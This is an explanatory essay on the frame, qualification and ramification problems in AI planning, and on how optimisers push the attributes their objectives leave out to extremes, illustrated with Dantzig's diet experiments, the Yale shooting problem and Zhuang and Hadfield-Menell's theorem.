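# The frame problem in machine decision-making: why AI recommendations optimise only over the conditions someone specified

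## What the frame problem is and what a machine recommendation depends on

The frame problem is the difficulty of getting a reasoning system to consider the facts relevant to an action without working through all the irrelevant ones. The artificial intelligence (AI) researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969 as a technical puzzle about logic, and philosophers later applied the name to a wider question about relevance. The problem matters for any computer system that recommends a course of action, because such a system ranks options only by what its designers, data and user have supplied, and people leave out much that seems too obvious to mention.

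George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the standard method for solving linear programs (problems of making a weighted sum as large or small as possible within fixed limits), ran into this when he let a computer choose his meals. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalled that his doctor had told him to lose weight in the early 1950s. He gave the computer data on more than 500 foods, capped the day at 1,500 calories and asked for the diet that would leave him feeling fullest, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data source listed as a weak acid with no water content. He removed vinegar, and the next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water, spat out the brine, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional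 requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The computer then proposed two pounds of bran, and when he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne, who had been reading the menus, then put him on her own diet, using the ideas she liked from them, and he lost 22 pounds.

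### What goes into a recommendation

Each of those menus was the best one available on the facts in the machine. A recommendation in this sense is the option with the highest score under an objective, among the options that satisfy the constraints, according to a model of the world. The *objective* is the quantity that the system tries to make as large or as small as possible. A *constraint* is a limit that a proposal must respect to count as admissible. In symbols, the system picks

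the option *a* with the highest *U*(*M*(*a*, *D*)), provided that *M*(*a*, *D*) satisfies every constraint in *C*,

where *D* is the data, *M* is the model that predicts what follows from choosing *a*, and *U* is the objective. Now take two eaters who differ in some respect, say that one has high blood pressure, and suppose that *D*, *M*, *U* and *C* are the same for both. The formula returns the same diet for both. However much the difference matters to the eater, it has no route into the answer.

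The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, from an online handbook of optimisation, gives a simple example with three foods: corn at 0.18 a portion, milk at 0.23 and bread at 0.05. The diet must supply 2,000 to 2,250 calories and 5,000 to 50,000 units of vitamin A as cheaply as possible, with at most ten portions of any food. The cheapest diet is ten portions of milk, ten of bread and just under two of corn, for 3.15. Without the ten-portion limit, it is ten portions of milk, about twelve of bread and no corn, for about 2.91, so the first diet included corn only because of the limit on other foods. Both diets include ten portions of milk even for someone who cannot digest it, because the problem has no condition about that.

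A condition can be missing from the data, the model, the objective or the constraints, and the diet problem has examples of each.

- **Data.** In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out a cheap adequate diet from 77 foods with published retail prices. As Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts, Stigler admitted that the list left out almost all fresh fruit, along with nuts and fresh fish, so no calculation on it could recommend them. Even a food on the list could hide a difference: the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple ran from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety.
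- **Model.** A linear model credits the two-hundredth bouillon cube with exactly as much fullness as the first. What a stomach does with 200 of them is not in it.
- **Objective.** Dantzig's fullness score gave no points for taste.
- **Constraints.** Nothing limited the salt.

The same condition can often go in more than one place. For example, Dantzig could have subtracted points for salt in the objective instead of limiting the number of bouillon cubes. When a system takes requests in ordinary language, the user's instructions largely serve as the objective and constraints.

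An *encoded condition* is a fact or requirement that the system's data, model, objective, constraints or instructions represent. A *missing condition* is one that a good decision depends on but that the system does not represent or does not use. A system can hold a fact and still ignore it, and *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) explains some failures of language models this way. A *machine proposal* is the option the system outputs, which a person or another system may carry out.

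### Wrong values and wrong goals

The vinegar mistake was different in kind from the salt mistake. The table had a column for water content, but one entry in it was wrong. Someone could find that error by checking the table against a better source, without thinking of any new kind of fact. Checking existing entries would not have revealed the salt limit, because the table had no entry for it.

A system can also optimise for a goal that its user does not have. Stigler's objective was the lowest cost, and he acknowledged that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for palatability, variety and the prestige of different foods. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to apply Dantzig's method to Stigler's data, and they reduced the yearly cost from $39.93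 to $39.69. That diet correctly answered Stigler's question, but it would have been no use to Dantzig in the 1950s, who was not trying to save money and replaced the objective altogether.

A wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from a condition missing from the objective, and leaving out taste could count as either. One rough test is to show the user the objective. If the user says "yes, but you forgot the taste", a condition is missing, but if the user says "I never wanted the cheapest diet", the goal is wrong.

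### The frame problem and its relatives

In the narrow sense, the frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object that someone paints blue and then moves from the house to the garden. One formula describes how painting affects colour, and another describes how moving affects position. Together they imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving it changed its colour. Logicians have since found workable solutions, and the entry calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved".

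The wide frame problem is how a reasoner can tell which facts matter to a decision without examining all the facts it has. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, emphasises that relevance shifts with context. When a robot lifts a tea-cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning, the bare patch of shelf matters instead. If a spoon was standing in the cup, the spoon has moved too. This version of the problem remains open, and some logicians dislike the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* objects that so broad a reading loses contact with the real logical problems. That is a fair complaint about the name, but people who rely on machine proposals still face the wide problem.

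The *qualification problem* is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an action to work. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement to add to the list.

The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of stating all the indirect effects of an action. When you walk into a room, your shirt enters it too. Opening one lock of a two-lock suitcase opens the suitcase only if the other lock is already open.

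Newer methods have not eliminated these old problems. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3) on reasoning about actions and found that the models' errors were closely related to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

The *closed-world assumption* treats whatever is not stated as false or irrelevant. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Reiter noted that this presumes total knowledge of the domain, which an airline does have about its own flights. Dantzig's program in effect applied the same assumption to salt, allowing any amount because no limit had been specified.

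An *open environment* is a setting in which nobody can list in advance the facts that may matter. McCarthy contrasted such settings with puzzles, using the well-known one in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle's wording doesn't rule one out. This is cheating by the conventions of puzzles. At a real river, McCarthy observed, the absence of a bridge would be only a hypothesis, and a sensible person might go and look for one.

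### Three robots and a bomb

In his 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story which suggests that simply adding more facts is a much less promising remedy for a missing condition than it seems.

A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but had not inferred that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

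The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. Faced with the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, tags implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it must first add to a list. It is still sitting outside the door when the bomb goes off.

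More facts would not have saved R1, which already had the decisive one, and they would have given R1D1 more to work through. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect knowledge of the odds. It assigns a probability of 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. The second probability is the one that matters, but R1D1 can't tell that from its value. Adding facts about relevance is not enough either. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who noted that in a system of logical deduction every added axiom permits more conclusions and removes none. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted conclusions in place and add statements that they are irrelevant, which is roughly what R2D1 was compiling.

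According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, the difficulty lies in working out what is relevant to a task. The entry uses the example of a search engine, which can pick out every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" from several billion in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has worked out that bananas and mandolins are relevant and typed in the two words.

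A better objection is that Dennett's robots store their knowledge as sentences and reason by deduction, and current language models do not. They do not freeze outside the door, but they can still overlook a fact in front of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 500 everyday questions, each with two possible answers, in which the prompt stated the deciding constraint. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%, where guessing would give 50%. For 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models gave the wrong answer. The errors came when an obvious shortcut conflicted with the stated constraint, so the failure is closer to R1's than to R1D1's. Stating the condition was usually enough for the better models, which is more than one would expect from Dennett's story, but it did not guarantee a correct answer.

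People overlook things too. Dennett mentions piano movers who walk through the whole job beforehand and still meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking progress as they go. A system that produces a finished proposal leaves much of that checking to whoever receives it.

When a machine proposal turns out badly, it helps to ask which condition was missing, who knew it, why it was not in the system, how the gap showed, and what repaired it. Dantzig's doctor knew about the salt, as did practically anyone Dantzig might have asked, but in other cases only one driver or nurse may know the missing condition. The designers may have left it out because they thought it too obvious to state or too expensive to collect. It may also have been *tacit knowledge*, which people use in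 their work without having written it down, and often without being able to. Anyone can see that 200 bouillon cubes is absurd, but Conversable Economist warns that other results can be deeply flawed in ways that are not obvious, and those may be noticed only once they do harm. The repair might be a new constraint, a different objective, or an *override*, meaning a person's decision to depart from the machine proposal. Anne Dantzig's diet was an override, though she kept the parts of the printouts that she thought were good.

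## A robot planner written in logic

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that one person could telephone another. They had in mind a program whose designers would describe the world and the available actions in logical formulas. The program would then look for a sequence of actions that provably led to its goal. In the telephone example, the caller looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down seven premises, including that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home, but the conclusion did not follow. The premises did not imply that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

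They repaired the proof by adding a condition that looking up a number changes neither of these things, and admitted that the repair was ad hoc. Anyone could have supplied the missing condition, but they had left it out because it was too obvious to write down. They discovered the omission when the proof failed, which is about the least harmful way to find one.

### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes used a notation called the *situation calculus*. A *situation* is the state of the whole world at one instant. Nobody could write that out in full, so the program works with a limited number of facts about it. An action leads from one situation to the next, and an *effect axiom* is a formula stating what the action changes.

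The painting example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two effect axioms:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

The robot paints a red object, A, blue and then moves it to the garden. A world in which moving an object turns it green would satisfy both axioms. The program can prove only what is true in every world that satisfies the axioms, so it cannot prove that A is still blue.

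The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which are formulas stating what an action leaves alone. This example needs two:

- If x had colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x was at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterwards.

The number of these extra formulas grows quickly. With M actions and N properties, there are M × N pairs of an action and a property, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For example, 20 actions and 100 properties make 2,000 pairs. If each action changes three properties, 60 of those pairs are effects, and the designer must write frame axioms for the other 1,940. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *Actions*, put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × M × N, because they count one axiom for a property staying true and another for it staying false.

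The axioms can also be false. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes a world of toy blocks in which a robot lifts block B off block A. A frame axiom guarantees that block C, which had nothing on top of it before the lift, has nothing on top of it afterwards. That axiom is false if lifting B causes block D to land on C. The designer therefore has to write nearly 2,000 formulas, any of which may have exceptions.

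### Assuming that nothing else changes

People seem to manage with one general rule: things stay as they are unless something changes them. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a designer writes that moving an object never changes its colour, then adds a formula saying that moving an object into a pot of paint does. The
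 second formula does not cancel the first, so the program can derive both that an object moved into the paint kept its colour and that it did not.

From the late 1970s, logicians therefore built *nonmonotonic* logics, in which adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. In Reiter's *default logic*, a single rule replaces all the frame axioms. The program concludes that a fact that held before an action still holds afterwards, unless its other facts or conclusions rule that out.

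McCarthy's version was *circumscription*, a formal way of jumping to the conclusion that the only things with some property are those that can be shown to have it. In a simple example from *Circumscription and philosophy* (McCarthy, 1979), the stated facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and circumscribing "is a block" leads to the conclusion that there are no other blocks.

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) applies this to the frame problem by circumscribing abnormality. A fact is *abnormal* with respect to an action if the action makes the fact stop being true in that situation. The designer writes one persistence axiom, which states that every fact stays true after an action unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that action. Circumscription then limits the abnormalities to those the axioms force. In the painting example, nothing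 forces A's colour to be abnormal with respect to moving, so A is still blue in the garden. If the designer later adds a formula about pots of paint, that conclusion no longer follows in cases where the formula makes A's colour abnormal.

### The Yale shooting problem

This looked like a solution until somebody worked through a small example in detail. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote four axioms about a person and a gun:

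- **Start.** The person is alive in situation S0.
- **Loading.** After a loading action, the gun is loaded.
- **Shooting.** If the gun is loaded, the person is dead after a shooting action, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that action.
- **Persistence.** A fact that is true before an action is true after it, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

Someone then loads the gun (leading to S1), waits a while (S2) and shoots (S3). No axiom assigns any effect to waiting. The program should conclude that the person is dead in S3.

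A *model* is a complete history that satisfies all the axioms, and it is *minimal* if removing any abnormality would violate an axiom. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in every minimal model, so it cannot choose between the two here.

| | Expected model | Unloading model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
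| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive |
| The only abnormality | being alive, with respect to shooting | being loaded, with respect to waiting |

To build the expected model, start at S0 and work forwards, assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless an axiom forces it. The person survives the loading. The gun stays loaded through the wait. At S2 the gun is loaded, so the shooting axiom forces an abnormality, and the person dies. (The gun is still loaded afterwards because no axiom mentions ammunition.)

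The unloading model comes from working backwards from the shooting, assuming that being alive is *not* abnormal with respect to shooting. By the shooting axiom, the gun then cannot have been loaded at S2. But it was loaded at S1, so by the persistence axiom being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. In this model, the gun becomes unloaded while nobody does anything, and the person lives.

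Both models have exactly one abnormality, which is the minimum possible. Without any, the gun would stay loaded through the wait, and the shooting axiom would then require one. Circumscription therefore does not favour either model, and the program can conclude only that the person is alive or dead in S3.

The unloading model is absurd because the gun unloads during the wait without any cause, whereas an axiom explains why a shot from a loaded gun kills. Counting both changes simply as abnormalities ignores that difference. Hanks and McDermott showed that default logic and a third nonmonotonic logic, which McDermott had helped invent, have the same problem.

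Hanks and McDermott discussed two repairs. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the model in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which selects the expected model. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that the designer could state such an order of preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that the designer must first know which conclusions are right and then find an ordering that produces them. They also pointed out that preferring late changes can give the wrong answer. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. Their axioms contain an action called "wait" with no specified duration, so a program using them would treat five minutes and five years alike.

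### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that stays within classical logic. Brachman and Levesque set it out as follows. For each property F, the designer collects every condition under which an action makes F true, and calls the collection P_F. The designer does the same for the conditions under which an action makes F false, and calls that N_F. One formula then covers F:

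F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P_F(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N_F(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The symbol ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, x has property F after an action if and only if either the action gave it F, or it had F already and the action did not take F away. This is the *successor state axiom* for F.

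Brachman and Levesque's example is being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if one of these holds:

- the action was dropping it, and it is fragile;
- the action was a bomb exploding next to it;
- it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

Under the axiom for colour, an object is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. A was blue before the move, and moving it to the garden is not a painting action, so A is still blue in the garden. The program needs no separate statement that moving preserves colour, because the axiom covers every action, including unrelated ones such as opening a door.

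The same treatment solves the Yale example. Loading is the only listed way for the gun to become loaded, and nothing listed unloads it. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills the victim.

With 20 actions and 100 properties, the designer now writes 100 successor state axioms, 20 precondition axioms stating when each action is possible, and formulas stating that differently named actions are different. This is far fewer formulas than the 1,940 frame axioms needed before. The successor state axioms also stay reasonably short, because each grows only with the number of actions that affect its property.

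Successor state axioms reduce what the designer has to write. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes this representational frame problem, which the axioms solve, from an inferential one, which remains. To compute the whole state of the world after an action, a program still has to carry over each unchanged fact, and Thielscher developed a different calculus to reduce that work.

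### A complete list of causes

To derive the successor state axiom, the designer assumes that P_F and N_F contain all the conditions under which any action changes F. Brachman and Levesque call this the *completeness assumption*. It applies the closed-world assumption from Reiter's airline database to causes instead of flights. For example, if no listed action changes an object's colour, the axiom implies that its colour stays the same.

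The colour axiom above lists painting as the only way to change a colour. When the robot lowers the blue object A into the pot of white paint, the program represents the action as a Move, so it proves that A is still blue.

That is worse than having only the two original effect axioms, which left the colour open. A designer who tried to prove anything about the colour from those would have noticed that something was missing. Now the proof succeeds, and someone has to look into the pot to find the error. Brachman and Levesque list "no inadvertent omissions" as one advantage of generating frame axioms automatically from effect axioms. They are right about the frame axioms, but if the designer forgets an *effect*, the same procedure turns the omission into a false frame axiom. Reiter qualified his claim in the title of his 1991 paper, which called the solution simple and added "(sometimes)".

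Brachman and Levesque's slides include a small planner that shows how this could spoil an ordinary task. Two objects, A and B, are on a table, and the robot must clear the table. The program derives a four-step plan: pick up A, put A on the floor, pick up B, put B on the floor. The plan is provably correct given the program's axioms, under which an object on the table stays there until the robot picks up that object. Suppose that A is a tray and B is a cup standing on it. When the robot lifts the tray, the cup goes too, but in the program's description of the world the cup is still on the table. At the third step, the robot goes to pick up a cup that is already on the floor.

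A designer could fix this case by adding a rule that lifting an object also lifts whatever stands on it, but would first have to think of the rule or see the robot reach for the cup. Other gaps cannot be filled this way. The basic situation calculus treats every change as the result of a named action, so it cannot represent outside events, such as another person removing the cup while the robot is busy.

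### The rowboat

Specifying effects is the easier half of the designer's task. The designer must also specify when each action is possible, and Reiter's solution calls for one precondition axiom per action, again with "if and only if". In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. The table-clearing planner requires only that the robot is holding nothing. This is fine for a lecture example with two light objects on a table, but if one of the objects were too heavy to lift, the planner would still include picking it up in the plan.

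McCarthy's rowboat example of the qualification problem shows why adding conditions one at a time does not produce a complete list. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his 1980 paper, an "inventive dunce" is told the standard solution to the river-crossing puzzle and objects that the boat might have a leak, or no oars. When the questioner adds to the puzzle that the boat is sound and has oars, the dunce suggests that a sea monster may swim up the river and swallow it.

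McCarthy and Hayes had already met the same thing in the telephone example. Having repaired the proof, they listed ways in which looking up a number and dialling it might still fail:

- the page with the number is missing from the book, or someone has inked the number out;
- the caller is blind;
- the telephone company printed the wrong number;
- the other person got a telephone only recently;
- the telephone system is out of order;
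- the other person has suddenly become incapacitated.

They could have gone on for as long as they liked, and they concluded that excluding each difficulty separately was impractical.

In a small world, a designer can write a complete effect axiom. With 20 fixed actions, the designer can check which of them change an object's colour. But the designer can't list everything that might stop a boat from crossing, because the obstacle may not be one of the robot's own actions or anything else the designer has named. Reiter's solution had confined missing conditions to the list of effects, but here they can also occur outside it.

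McCarthy quantified over obstacles instead of listing them. The designer writes that a boat can cross a river unless *something* prevents it. Circumscription then yields the conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If the facts do not imply a leak or a lack of oars, the program concludes that the boat is usable. As McCarthy admitted, the rule taken literally conveys nothing, since it amounts to saying that one can use a tool unless one can't. It is useful in practice because it suggests making a plan that uses the boat.

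Circumscription describes well how sensible people start planning, and it removes the need to rule out obstacles such as sea monsters explicitly, but it does not help find the leak. McCarthy wrote that the conclusion is correct only if all the relevant facts have been "taken into account", and circumscription cannot check that. He also noted that a program with such a plan might carry it out immediately or first look for more facts that might require changing it. Somebody has to choose between these options based on things outside the logic, such as how cold the water is and whether the passengers can swim.

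McCarthy thought probabilities would not help. People picture the normal crossing before any sea monster occurs to them, so when they make the plan, they do not yet have the set of possibilities to which they would need to assign probabilities. A planner could assign a well-judged probability to a leak only after someone had thought of leaks.

According to Gryz, the Cyc project began in Texas in 1984 and aimed to enter about 100 million pieces of common sense by hand, such as that water flows downhill and that nobody can walk through a closed door. As many as 30 people at a time went through newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries and advertisements sentence by sentence to identify what a reader already had to know. After six years they had entered over a million pieces, roughly one per cent of the goal. Gryz adds that such a database is useless without a mechanism for applying it to real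 problems. Language models have since acquired much of this material without manual entry, but they still fail to account for unstated preconditions.

### The dispute over relevance

A planner with Reiter's axioms works from lists a person wrote. Philosophers wanted to know how any reasoner could write such lists itself or manage without them.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that it is impossible to specify in advance what might matter. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider when the robot acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer was that anything could be relevant, just as evidence for a scientific theory can come from any field. For example, a newspaper report about a dam upstream can bear on whether to take the boat. Fodor later compared the robot's problem to Hamlet's problem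 of when to stop thinking, and he regarded this problem as a fundamental barrier to explaining human belief as computation.

Fodor also attacked the law of inertia itself. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The example causes no technical difficulty, because a logician can write that effect in one short formula. But it shows that the law of inertia works only for a sensible choice of properties, which logic does not supply. In the planner, a designer picked the 100 properties. If "wet" is not among them, the robot may carry the freshly painted object across a white carpet, however carefully the designer wrote the axioms for colour and position.

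Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Gryz). Fodor did use the name for the wide problem, but solving the narrow one does not answer his objection, as the carpet example shows.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that the natural response to Fodor, telling the program which facts matter in each context, leads to a "regress of contexts". A program with one list of facts for making tea and another for cleaning the cupboard must still recognise which context it is in, and it can do so only by picking out relevant features of the scene. To recognise a tea-making situation, the robot has to pay attention to the kettle and ignore the dust. Which features are relevant to recognising that situation depends on some wider context, which the program must also recognise.

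The argument is persuasive against the idea that rules alone could determine what is relevant, but it does not prove that the regress continues in every practical case. In chess or a world of toy blocks, the regress stops at once because the designer has fixed the context and the program never has to recognise it. The dispute is about settings where nobody has fixed the context. People cope in these settings, and Dreyfus attributed this to a background familiarity with how things behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he did not explain how people use that familiarity to identify what is relevant. Dreyfus also criticised the robots of his ally Rodney Brooks, which did without a stored description of the world, for responding only to fixed features and not to changing significance.

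McDermott thought practising programmers had little to worry about, and subtitled a 1987 paper *Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. He pointed out that most programs follow a "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that an action is known to change and leave every other fact alone, without examining it. The word *frame* comes from a similar method that McCarthy and Hayes suggested in 1969, in which the designer attaches a set of properties to a frame, describes each action by the properties it changes, and assumes the rest stay the same.

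The strategy reduces computation, because a program with a million stored facts does not have to look through them every time the robot moves an arm. Dennett's R1D1 would never have considered whether pulling out the wagon would change the colour of the walls. But R1 was following the same strategy when it pulled out the wagon with the bomb still on it. Leaving a fact alone is safe only if the fact has not changed, so the strategy relies on someone having worked out beforehand what each action changes.

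McDermott also replied that people miss things too. A novice chess player may lose a queen despite having all the information needed to foresee it. Herbert Simon and others had developed accounts of *bounded rationality*, in which a reasoner with limited time does well to stop thinking before it has considered everything, accepting that it will make some mistakes. On this view, Fodor set the standard too high when he asked how the robot could know that it had revised every belief it should, because nobody knows that about themselves.

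This seems right, and it makes the comparison with Hamlet much weaker. Fodor answered that it leaves his original question unanswered. If a reasoner considers only some of the facts, something must determine which ones, and human fallibility does not show how. The reply also establishes only that people and programs both overlook conditions. Whether they overlook the same ones matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to act on a plan. A person who sets off for the river without thinking about the oars will notice that they are missing on reaching the boat, while a planner whose axioms do not mention oars will still have "row across" as the next step.

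## An objective with one factor left out

A planner with no axiom about oars may still produce a plan that works, because nothing in the plan removes the oars. An optimiser, however, can remove a factor that its objective leaves out. If that factor uses the same money, time or space as the quantity in the objective, the highest-scoring option gives those resources to the quantity that earns points. In Dantzig's diet, tasty food and filling food competed for the same calories, and only fullness earned points, so the computer proposed bran.

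The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The extreme can be high as well as low. For example, Dantzig's objective also ignored salt, and the amount of salt went up.

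### Ten units and two uses

Suppose someone has 10 units of a resource, such as hours, to split between two uses, with *x* units going to one and *y* to the other. The true value of a split is √x + √y, so each extra unit given to a use adds less than the one before.

| Instruction | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise √x + √y | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Maximise x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Maximise x, with y at least 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
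| Pick a split at random | varies | varies | 4.22 on average |

Scoring only x gives 3.16, the lowest possible result when all ten units are used. A person who knew nothing about either use and split the units at random would do much better on average. The harm therefore comes from leaving out a factor and then searching thoroughly for the highest score.

The floor of 2 in the third row is crude, since the right amount of y is 5, but it still recovers about four-fifths of the loss. Someone can write such a floor knowing that y matters but not how much.

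The result depends heavily on the true value function. If it is ln(x) + ln(y), the best split is again 5 and 5, for a value of 3.22. Scoring x alone can then do unlimited damage, because the value falls without limit as y approaches zero. It is −2.30 with y at 0.01 and −6.91 with y at 0.0001. The value of water or sleep is closer to this function than to the square root. If the true value is 3x + y, leaving out y does no harm, because the complete objective also puts all ten units into x, for a value of 30. The floor of 2 on y would reduce that to 26.

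The size of the harm depends on how far the omitted factor, y, can shrink and how much value is lost as it does. It also depends on whether x and y share a resource. If y had its own budget, maximising x would not affect it.

The starting point also matters. Suppose the current split is 2 and 8, worth 4.24, and a system gradually raises x. The true value climbs to 4.47 at 5 and 5, returns to 4.24 at 8 and 2, and then drops to 3.16. Anyone who evaluated the system over the first three units of that increase would see the score and the true value rise together, and might reasonably conclude that x was a good objective.

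The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's remark is obviously true. Maximising a variable may push it to values that would not otherwise occur, but an objective might only require a plausible value. An instruction to set x to 6, for example, doesn't make the system take the remaining four units from y. That is a sensible reason to prefer targets to maxima, but if x fluctuates and the system must keep it as close to 6 as possible, it again has a use for those four units, as a reserve.

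### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalised this pattern as a theorem. Their model has a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. More of any attribute is better for the human, but raising one uses up some of the room allowed by a shared constraint. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

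The human gives the robot an objective that mentions only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final.

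This does not yet show that the outcome is bad, as the 3x + y case demonstrates. Their main theorem gives a condition under which it must be. For every value *u*, the set of states that satisfy the shared constraint and are worth at least u to the human must be *compact*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If this condition holds and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, every incomplete objective eventually brings the human's value down to u or below, however low u is. If the compactness condition fails, at least one incomplete objective escapes this result.

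With 3x + y, the condition fails if y can fall without limit, because trading y for x keeps adding value. The condition holds, for example, when value and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute has a positive minimum cost per unit, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer scores only revenue and quality. The true value is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

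The best ranking sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Scoring only revenue and quality, with equal weight, gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes the designer scores. The loss stops when the unscored attributes reach zero, so the example doesn't show unlimited harm. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources up again.

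### Which assumptions hold in practice

A shared limit is common, since most organisations have a fixed amount of money, staff time or space. It is much less safe to assume that lowering *any* unmentioned attribute helps the objective. A farm that scores only its harvest over ten years still has to keep the soil fertile, because the harvest depends on it. The farm therefore has reason to protect fertility without scoring it separately, though it may neglect the soil near the end of the ten years.

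How fully a system optimises depends on its software. Dantzig's method finds the exact best answer to a linear problem, while other systems search for a limited time or choose from a short list of options written by a person. The theorem describes the eventual result of optimisation but not how soon a system reaches it.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) identifies two problems with the compactness condition. The condition guarantees harm only if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising x alone gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than the starting point x = y = 3, which is worth 6, but slightly better than x = y = 2, which is worth 4.

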